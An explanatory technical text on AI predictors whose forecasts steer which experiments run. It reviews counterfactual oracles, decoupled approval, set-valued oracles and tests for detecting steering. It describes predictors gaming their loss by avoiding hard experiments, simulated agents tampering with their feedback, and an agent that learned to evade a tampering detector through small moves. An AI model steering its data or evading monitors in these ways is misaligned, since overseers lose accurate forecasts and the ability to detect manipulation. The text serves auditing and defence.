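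Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the actual chance. A predictor could bring the marker to +10 and hold it there by forecasting 0.75 when the marker is left of +10 and 0.25 when it is to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, so checking accuracy wouldn't reveal the steering.

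The predictor can't bring the marker to +10 from every starting position, because swapping left and right changes no prior probability. If it reports 0.75 at position 5, it must report 0.25 at position −5, and at position 0 it must report 0.5. So if it pulls the marker toward +10 from one side of zero, it must pull it toward −10 from the other.

Bengio and colleagues give two limits. First, the mirror leaves position 0 unchanged, so it does not rule out a predictor that pulls the marker toward 0 from both sides. Such a predictor also makes the walk more predictable, since a forecast of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.562 and a forecast of 0.5 has 0.693. Ruling out this predictor would require another symmetry. Second, the protection depends on how many symmetries exist and whether the predictor's query language can express the swapped events, which the paper does not analyse. The example also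 assumes that all released forecasts are equally likely beforehand.

In the A/B loop, B is equally likely to succeed or fail, so a rearrangement can swap the two outcomes. An invariant predictor must therefore give both the same probability, 0.5. The symmetry constrains the predictor less when the odds are uneven, because any rule that depends only on the honest probability satisfies it. For example, an invariant predictor could report 0.4 for every event with a probability of 0.6, and 0.6 for every event with a probability of 0.4. Only the loss on recorded results would correct that predictor.

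A randomly initialized network will almost certainly break the symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be invariant, not every predictor it produces along the way. They concede that this is hard to test from outside. An engineer can more easily read the training code and look for a signal that depends on what happens after release.

### What the rules guarantee over many runs

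Suppose a laboratory trains a predictor on a fixed dataset, uses its forecasts to choose experiments, adds the results to the dataset and trains a second predictor in a new run. No update can reward the first predictor for influencing those results, because they don't exist until its run is over. The second run uses the results, but its updates change only the second predictor. No run computes the data term, however many runs there are.

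This guarantee covers only the updates. Bengio and colleagues forbid a run's forecasts from causing any record in that run's dataset, but allow them to cause later records. In the second run, the first predictor's forecasts are part of the past, which no rearrangement changes, so the symmetry can't show whether the first predictor steered the data.

The argument for the second run also assumes that nobody built its dataset adversarially, and Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. In a loop, however, the first predictor helped choose that dataset. The assumption is reasonable if that predictor was honest, but if it was steering, it may itself be the adversary that the argument excludes. Each run's safety therefore depends partly on the honesty of earlier predictors, and the paper leaves interactions between several predictors to future work.

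The case for accuracy also assumes that the dataset becomes fully informative about the world as it grows. This assumption can fail even when predictors are honest. If a few unlucky results lead the laboratory to give up on B, more data won't reveal B's success rate. Giving every option a minimum probability of being selected therefore helps make the argument apply to a loop in which predictions influence what data is collected.

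Even if every training run obeys the rules, an outer loop can bring back the data term between runs. The formal requirement addresses the checkpoint rule within one training process, but the paper's introduction states more broadly that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future predictors. A laboratory should apply the broader rule to the whole project, including decisions about which settings to reuse and which model line to continue.

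Retraining only when loss is high can favour a predictor that avoids B, even if no one compares predictors. Suppose engineers retrain whenever the expected live loss is above 0.3, and each new version forecasts B from ten fresh results. A version that reports 0.5 has a loss of 0.375, so the engineers replace it. A version that saw three successes or fewer reports at most 0.3, has a loss of at most 0.273 and stays in use. Each new version has a 17% chance of this, so the chance that one of the first twelve stays in use is about 90%. Retraining on fixed dates removes this pressure.

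Starting each training run from the previous run's weights is also risky. The bound on dangerous predictors limits how much their share can grow from its starting level in each run, but this growth can compound across runs. Starting from new random weights avoids this but takes more computing time.

A learned selector needs its own rule. Bengio and colleagues let a learned component choose which outside tools to consult, provided that it is judged by whether it lowers the training objective and not by some outcome in the world. A laboratory that applies this rule to its selector must also measure the objective on a fixed set of questions. Otherwise the selector can lower the average by requesting another hundred runs of A.

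### Grading only the forecasts that nobody read

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid producing a predictor that tries to steer outcomes. An older approach assumes the predictor may try to steer and ensures that steering can't increase its reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a question-answering system that may be arbitrarily intelligent and aims only to maximize its reward. Most of the time, the system shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.

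The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the system gains nothing by influencing the first.

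In one round out of ten, a laboratory could hide the forecasts and choose between A and B by coin toss. Steering brings no advantage in those rounds, because an honest predictor has a lower expected loss than one that reports 0.1 for B.

Relying on erased rounds leaves much less data. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that a question about a medical treatment works only if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure. Out of 1,000 rounds, 100 would be erased, and about 50 of those would run B. An estimate of B's success rate from 50 runs has a standard error of 0.071, compared with 0.022 from the 500 runs of B that honest forecasts would produce without erasures. A laboratory that trains by ordinary gradient descent doesn't need to limit its training to the erased rounds, because its updates already ignore the choice of data. It can train on all the results and use the erased rounds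 to compare models or calculate rewards.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have remained correct after publication. The network's error went to zero for forecasts that were erased before investors saw them, but not for published ones.

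*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects to questions that assume nobody reads the answer, because anyone who reads the answer knows the assumption is false. The objection is serious for forecasts of company profits, but it does not matter when forecasts affect only which experiment runs. B succeeds half the time whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

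Other predictors must not influence the erased rounds either. If the laboratory responds to an erasure by consulting a second model, the first is predicting a world in which people read the second model's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking another oracle the same question. In a laboratory, this rules out using last month's predictor to choose the experiment in an erased round. Earlier forecasts can also influence the round through the list of candidates, if chemists read those forecasts before drawing up the list.

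*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. This would remove the need for the unguided experiments, but the answers would depend on how well that model represents a world without the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This does little to help a laboratory, because the oracle can steer the A/B loop with a single number.

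### Grading a separate draw

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar problem for reinforcement-learning agents that can interfere with their own feedback. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and is trained only on a supervisor's evaluation of the other.

Suppose the action the agent carries out adds 10 points to whatever the supervisor reports. Any action being evaluated would receive the same extra points, so on average they cancel out of the update. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every evaluation. If tampering replaced all evaluations with a constant, the agent would learn nothing.

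The same method works for a language model that writes forecasts. In an earlier example, a model wrote 0.4 or 0.6 for B with equal probability, and reinforcement learning favoured 0.4 because that forecast made A more likely to run. If the laboratory acts on one draw and grades another against the result, B runs half the time on average, whichever forecast is graded.

| Forecast being graded | Average loss if the laboratory acts on it | Average loss if the laboratory acts on a separate draw |
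|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| 0.6 | 0.451 | 0.385 |

With separate draws, a forecast of 0.5 would score 0.375, better than either. The method also helps when forecasts change results. If the technician reads one draw and the laboratory grades the other, training moves the forecasts toward the honest forecast of 0.5625 rather than the best-scoring one, 0.571.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

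| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate draw | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate is probably accidental. Approval of a separate draw led to equally little tampering. These are averages of only two training runs per method, but tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs, except under ordinary reinforcement learning. The supervisor was also better than a real one would be, because it was a network trained with access to the true rewards.

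Penalizing steering when it is detected may teach a predictor to steer in ways that escape detection. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling removes the incentive from each update but not from comparisons between models. A model that always gives B a probability of 0.1 still makes B rare, whichever draw the laboratory grades, and its average loss is 0.171. A manager who keeps the model with the lowest live loss would therefore choose it.

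### A separate predictor for the selector

A laboratory can instead split the work between two models. One advises the selector, and the other trains on the results and supplies the forecasts that people rely on. Since the second model's forecasts never reach the selector, they can't affect which experiments run.

Suppose the advising model is frozen and reports 0.2 for B. In 1,000 rounds, B runs about 200 times. The second model can learn the correct rate of 0.5 from those runs, with a standard error of 0.035. No false report would lower its total loss. The laboratory can grade forecasts on all 1,000 results, compared with 100 if it erased one round in ten and graded only those.

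A frozen adviser never learns from its mistakes, however, so the laboratory eventually has to replace it. Engineers can promote the second model to adviser and begin grading a third. Each model is then graded only on data that a predecessor helped choose. A model whose only objective is to minimize its own graded loss gains nothing by steering the data after promotion, because its grading has ended. Alternatively, the adviser can keep learning from the data it selects. It may develop a bias, but this mainly wastes experiments as long as nobody uses its forecasts for other decisions.

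The separation fails if chemists see the second model's forecasts and adjust the candidate list or overrule the selector. It also fails if the engineers compare whole lines of models by their live losses, because a line whose advisers choose easy experiments will look better. Two models with the same starting weights and training data may also share mistakes, although neither has been rewarded for them.

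Uesato and colleagues mention a related technique in which engineers fit models of the world and of the reward to observational data, then train a policy only against those models. The policy's actions in simulation can't alter real records. A selector trained this way against a frozen predictor couldn't corrupt the laboratory's data during training, but it could learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

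### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's proposal addresses forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose a founder asks an oracle for her start-up's chance of success, and the chance would become 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 if the oracle announced that number. An oracle that picks one of the three is deciding the company's prospects. To remove that choice while leaving people free to respond to the forecast, Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

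A set C qualifies if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on C or any part of it:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here f(C′) is the chance of success if people act on C′. The empty set counts as a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the chance of success with no forecast. Heitzig proves that a smallest qualifying set always exists. A program can approach it by starting with f(∅) and repeatedly adding the results of announcing every subset of the set found so far.

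A report that must be an interval is often simple to calculate. Suppose that higher forecasts never lower the result, that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result, and that announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single number in it. The interval then runs from the chance of success with no forecast to the limit reached by repeatedly announcing the latest result as the next forecast. If B succeeds half the time when the technician sees no forecast, the sequence 0.5, 0.556, 0.562 and so on approaches 0.5625, so the report is the interval from 0.5 to 0.5625.

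The rule's designer still has to choose what the set must include. In Heitzig's start-up example, the chance of success without a forecast is 0.4. The smallest set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the sequence starting at 0.4 falls to 0.1. If the set must include every self-fulfilling number, it becomes the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which represents the possible outcomes more fairly but is much less informative.

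For training, a network estimates f for each hypothetical report, and a separate search chooses the report. Heitzig says that the network is graded on accuracy alone if no gradient passes back through the search's choice. That is true of the gradient updates, but it doesn't solve the selection problem in the A/B loop. Forecasts there don't change B's success rate, so the search has only one number it can report. If the network wrongly estimates 0.1, the search reports 0.1 and the laboratory rarely runs B. Comparing networks by their live losses would still favour one that makes this mistake.

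The set itself has a similar gap. Only the report people receive leads to an observed outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate f for the others. If the network wrongly estimates that announcing 0.9 would lead to 0.5, the set may omit 0.9 and the mistake may go undetected. Occasionally announcing a different report would test the estimate, but it would also give people an answer the rule didn't choose. The proposal is theoretical so far, with no trained system. A selector that needs one number would also need a fixed way to get it from an interval, or the discretion would return at that step.

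### Choosing among the designs

| Design | Most useful when | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset and no signal from deployment | Engineers retrain on recorded results | Checkpoints and settings need a common test | Biased data and comparisons between runs |
| Grading only unread forecasts | Training or model selection would otherwise use live results | An unguided experiment for each grade | Forecasts may be wrong once people read them |
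| Grading a separate draw | Reinforcement learning trains the forecasts | A second forecast each round | Comparing whole models on their own data |
| Separate predictor for the selector | People need forecasts they can trust for other decisions | A second model, and advice that grows stale | People may act on the graded forecasts |
| Set-valued report | Forecasts change results and several are self-fulfilling | Estimates for reports that nobody has received | Untested, and no help with missing results |

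For most laboratories, fixed datasets and a separate adviser are a sensible start, because they keep every result available for training. Weighted scores are an alternative when the same predictor must both advise the selector and be rewarded for accuracy. Hiding the forecasts in one round out of ten and choosing those experiments at random adds a shared test for checkpoints, settings and model lines, and lets B still be run sometimes when its forecast is low.

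## Testing a running loop

Someone who takes over an existing loop may not know how engineers trained its earlier predictors or chose among them. The loop's records and a few experiments can still show whether its forecasts are biased and whether its predictor steers.

### Warning signs in the records

The easiest sign to find is an average loss that falls while the range of experiments narrows. In the A/B loop, the loss drops from 0.375 to 0.120 when B's share of the runs falls from a half to a tenth. An auditor can recompute this year's loss with last year's mix of experiments. If the result is 0.375 again, the predictor hasn't improved. The auditor can measure the narrowing by taking the exponential of the mix's entropy, which gives the effective number of kinds of experiment. Here it falls from 2 to 1.38.

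Low forecasts that nobody checks are another sign. The auditor can list the candidates that the selector no longer runs, with the number of results behind each forecast. A forecast of 0.05 is probably sound if it rests on 200 runs, but it may not be if it rests on two failures from last year, since a compound that works half the time has a one in four chance of failing both runs.

Finally, a predictor may be well calibrated on selected experiments but not on ones chosen at random. Good calibration means, for example, that 30% of the experiments with a forecast of 0.3 succeed. Many laboratories haven't run any experiments chosen at random, so they can't look for this sign until they do.

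All three signs can have innocent causes. A laboratory that has found a good compound has every reason to narrow its search.

### Reserving a random share of experiments

To compare selected and random experiments, a laboratory can choose the experiment at random in one round out of ten. The program should record the forecasts before it decides whether the round will be random. Otherwise a predictor that could recognize random rounds might be accurate only in those.

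Suppose the auditor measures accuracy by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The number of experiments needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the squared errors and δ is the difference in their average that the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If σ is 0.25 and δ is 0.05, the test takes about 392 experiments per group.

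If one round in ten is reserved for random selection, the selected group is nine times as large as the random group, so its average is more precise. About 218 random experiments out of 2,180 in total are then enough. A project the size of LUMI-lab's search, with about 1,700 nanoparticles, would have 170 chosen at random and could detect a difference of 0.057.

However, an accurate predictor can fail this comparison. Correct forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.010 on A and 0.250 on B. If a tenth of the selected experiments and half of the random ones are B, their average errors are 0.034 and 0.130. The 0.096 gap comes entirely from the difficulty of the experiments. The auditor should therefore compare the groups within each kind of experiment, or weight the selected results to match the random mix.

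Squared error is also insensitive to moderate mistakes. A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected squared error, and with the same standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 9,800 experiments per group. Comparing the average forecast with the success rate usually works better. If the predictor reports 0.4 for B and B succeeds half the time, about 190 random runs of B will usually reveal the error. The auditor should do this separately for high and low forecasts, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

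Reserved rounds would quickly expose extreme steering. If one round in ten is reserved and decided by a coin toss, and the selector otherwise runs B with probability q, the report with the lowest total loss is about 0.02. Two successes in the first four reserved runs of B would be strong evidence against that forecast. But they would be equally strong evidence against an equally low forecast made by mistake.

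### Adding noise to released forecasts

An auditor also needs to know what the forecasts influence. Correlations won't show this, because tomorrow's forecasts usually resemble today's whether or not anyone acts on them. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) solves this by adding a little random noise to each prediction before release. The noise is unrelated to anything else in the system, so if later predictions depend on it, the released predictions must have influenced them.

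1. The program stores each forecast and releases it with a random amount added.
2. An analyst estimates how the next forecast normally depends on the stored one.
3. The analyst checks whether the remaining variation in the next forecast depends on the added noise.

The standard error of the estimated effect is roughly the natural noise divided by the added noise, divided again by the square root of the number of forecasts. In one set of simulations, Wager and colleagues used natural noise of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25, both in log odds. With 1,000 forecasts, those values give a standard error of about 0.06, so a laboratory could detect only fairly strong feedback.

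Wager and colleagues tried the method on a search engine classifier. Engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and feared that this would create harmful loops. The pilot used about 100,000 historical records rather than perturbing live predictions. The researchers fit the classifier on half of the records and added artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods, so that a high prediction could raise some of the classifier's next input features. The method recovered the general shape of this feedback, even though it assumes that feedback adds a fixed amount for each prediction, which wasn't true in the simulation. The pilot shows that the analysis can work on realistic data, but it doesn't show how a live system would respond to the noise.

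A laboratory can use the same noise to look for effects on which experiment runs, on its result and on the next forecast. In the A/B loop, randomly adding or subtracting 0.05 creates a difference of 0.1 in B's selection probability, which about 390 rounds of each kind are enough to detect. An effect on results can be much harder to find. When the technician takes extra care after a favourable forecast, the same noise changes B's success rate by only 0.011, and detecting that takes about 31,000 runs of B in each group. With noise of 0.3 in either direction, it takes fewer than 900. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes this tradeoff, in which more noise improves the measurement but makes the published predictions worse.

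Changing the released forecast and observing the next one can also reveal bias. Suppose the predictor reports 0.1 for B, whose true success rate is 0.5, and updates its stored forecast by gradient descent. If the laboratory releases 0.15, B runs three times as often as it does after a release of 0.05, so the stored forecast rises three times as fast on average. If the stored forecast is already 0.5, the extra runs don't move it on average. So if releasing a higher forecast makes the next one higher, that is a sign that the stored forecast is too low, provided that forecasts don't change the results themselves.

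This method's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know how the forecasts influence selection. It could detect, for instance, the effect of chemists reading the forecasts before they draw up the candidate list. But it can miss a selector that always takes the leading candidate. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, noise of 0.05 never changes the choice, although the forecasts determine it completely. Noise added to one compound's forecast can also affect forecasts for similar compounds through the shared network, so the auditor should give related compounds the same noise.

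The test could itself teach the predictor to steer if engineers reward it based on the loss that follows each released forecast, because the added noise produces training examples of low forecasts followed by easy experiments. Engineers should therefore leave the perturbed rounds out of any such reward.

### Changing the selector's rule

Adding noise can show that forecasts affect the choice of experiment, but not that the predictor chooses its forecasts for that effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test whether it does. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

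Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse moves in its chosen direction three times in four and otherwise slips the other way on ice. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start choosing left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

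The same idea suggests a test for the A/B loop. The selector normally runs B with probability q, so a lower forecast makes B less likely. The auditor can reverse the rule so that B runs with probability 1 − q, retrain the predictor and compare the forecasts. Accurate training leads to a forecast of 0.5 under both rules. A predictor that reported 0.1 to avoid B under the old rule would have to report 0.9 under the new one, and its total loss would be 0.171 in both cases.

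Kenton and colleagues list conditions for detecting an agent in this way. The change must alter which policy is best, the outcome must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the policy must be able to respond to the change. In a laboratory, the new rule must therefore stay in place long enough for its effects to appear in training. Each rule also needs several training runs, because forecasts vary by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, reliably detecting a shift of 0.1 takes five or six retrained predictors per rule.

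Selective data can produce the same shift without any steering. Forecasts for B that are too low persist under the old rule, and forecasts that are too high persist under the reversed rule, because in each case B rarely runs. In the earlier example of the red and blue compounds, red's average was 0.4375 when the laboratory retested the leader and 0.5625 when it retested the compound that did worse. A careless auditor could mistake that change for steering.

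Three controls help to identify the cause of a shift:

- **A selector that ignores the forecasts.** Kenton and colleagues check whether a system's response disappears when its actions no longer have any effect. The laboratory can repeat the sequence of experiments from the new rule with another predictor whose forecasts nobody uses. If those forecasts shift too, the new mix of experiments is probably responsible, as when a very small predictor has to give A and B the same forecast.
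- **Many random runs of B.** If the shift comes from too few results, it should shrink as random runs accumulate.
- **A grade that doesn't depend on the selected experiment.** The mouse stops adapting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Likewise, a predictor that steers to improve its grade should stop responding to the selector once it learns that the choice of experiment no longer affects the grade.

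The groups in these comparisons need separate training data. Si gives the example of a video service that ranks videos by predicted viewing time and the predicted chance that viewers will finish them. A test that gives viewing time more weight recommends more long videos. If engineers train one model on data from both groups, the predictions change for the control group too. Pooling data from two selector rules would similarly make their effects harder to tell apart.

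The auditor must also retrain every part of the system that learns from past data. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to remove a recommender's incentive to change people's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. But if engineers fit that model to past behaviour, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model and, through it, the recommender's policy. A predictor that engineers reward in a simulated laboratory could adapt to the real selector in the same way, even if it never receives a live grade.

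Kenton and colleagues say their method can mistake other systems for agents unless stronger assumptions hold, including that every agent always chooses the best available policy. They support the method with proofs and worked examples, which don't show how often it would be wrong about a trained network.

### Telling the explanations apart

Retraining tests the whole training process, so it can't alone show whether the finished predictor steers. Kenton and colleagues draw this distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a new environment but a frozen policy generally doesn't. An auditor should therefore also test a frozen copy of the predictor. The auditor can describe the same run of B to it twice, once as a completed run whose result is withheld and once as a live candidate. A predictor that searches for the lowest loss would output 0.5 for the completed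 run and a lower number for the live one.

The table shows what each explanation predicts when the selector uses the forecasts.

| Test | Bias from selective data | Incentive transmitted by training | Steering learned by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reserved experiments | Errors on experiments that rarely run, which shrink as random results enter training | No errors until the predictor pursues the incentive | Errors that keep hard experiments from running, which can persist despite random results |
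| Noise in released forecasts | The choice of experiment changes, and biased forecasts improve when B runs more | The choice changes, and forecasts may drift toward those followed by low losses | The choice changes, but this doesn't reveal why the predictor made its forecast |
| Changed selector and retraining | Lasting errors may change direction, but not if random results are plentiful | Forecasts move to exploit the new rule, even with plentiful random results | Forecasts move once the predictor learns the new rule, and a frozen copy may move if its inputs describe the rule |

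These explanations can also occur together, and several combinations of results remain ambiguous.

| Results | Possible explanations | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on random experiments, and forecasts that follow the selector's rule | Bias or steering | Retrain with many random runs of the neglected experiments |
| Errors on random experiments, but no response to the new rule | Bias, or steering that hasn't adapted to the rule | Keep the new rule for longer and add random runs |
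| Forecasts that respond only after retraining, despite plentiful random results | A transmitted incentive, or a steering predictor that has learned the new rule | Add a constant to B's losses and see whether the training update changes |
| No errors and no response to the new rule | No incentive, or one that the predictor hasn't learned to pursue | Inspect the training code and repeat the test on a stronger predictor |
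| A frozen copy that responds to a description of the rule | Steering, or an honest inference from the description | Ask about a rule that a coin toss selected |

The first combination is probably the most common. Suppose the predictor reports 0.1 for B because it has seen two successes in 20 runs. If another 200 random runs produce about 100 successes, the success rate across all the runs is about 0.46. If the forecast rises to about that level, the low forecast was probably due to a lack of data. If the predictor still reports 0.1 for live candidates but 0.46 for completed runs, steering is much more likely.

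### Why a small model can pass when a larger one would not

A laboratory can run the reserved experiments and the noise test on the predictor it already uses. The changed-selector test requires repeated retraining, so engineers will be tempted to run it on a smaller, cheaper model. If the test finds no problem in that model, the result may not apply to the larger one.

A small model may be unable to steer the selector without making its other forecasts worse. Suppose a very small predictor must give A and B the same forecast, and the selector runs B with probability equal to that forecast. Repeated retraining settles at a forecast of 0.664, with a total loss of 0.638. A forecast of 0.625 minimizes the total loss, but only reduces it to 0.632, because lowering the forecast for B also makes the forecast for A worse. An auditor would have trouble detecting such a small shift. A larger predictor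 with separate forecasts could cut its loss from 0.375 to 0.056 by lowering its forecast for B from 0.5 to zero.

A larger model may also learn more about the selector, or detect which experiments are live. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, only the more accurate recommenders appeared to exploit the incentive. This doesn't show at what size a laboratory predictor might begin to steer.

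Chance can affect test results for models of any size. In one of the 2020 unit tests, Q-learning agents failed in three of five runs. At that rate, two runs would both pass 16% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 45%, and 30 runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 10%.

A larger model can learn separate success rates for A and B, which removes the bias caused by using one forecast for both. As models grow, their accuracy on random experiments can therefore improve even while their tendency to steer gets stronger.

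External tests can't certify that training is free of the incentive. Bengio and colleagues point out that an auditor can show a violation of their invariance condition only by finding a symmetry that moves the relevant events, and the auditor may not know of one. The safest course is to run the changed-selector test on models of several sizes, inspect the training code, and repeat the reserved-experiment and noise tests whenever a new predictor goes into use.
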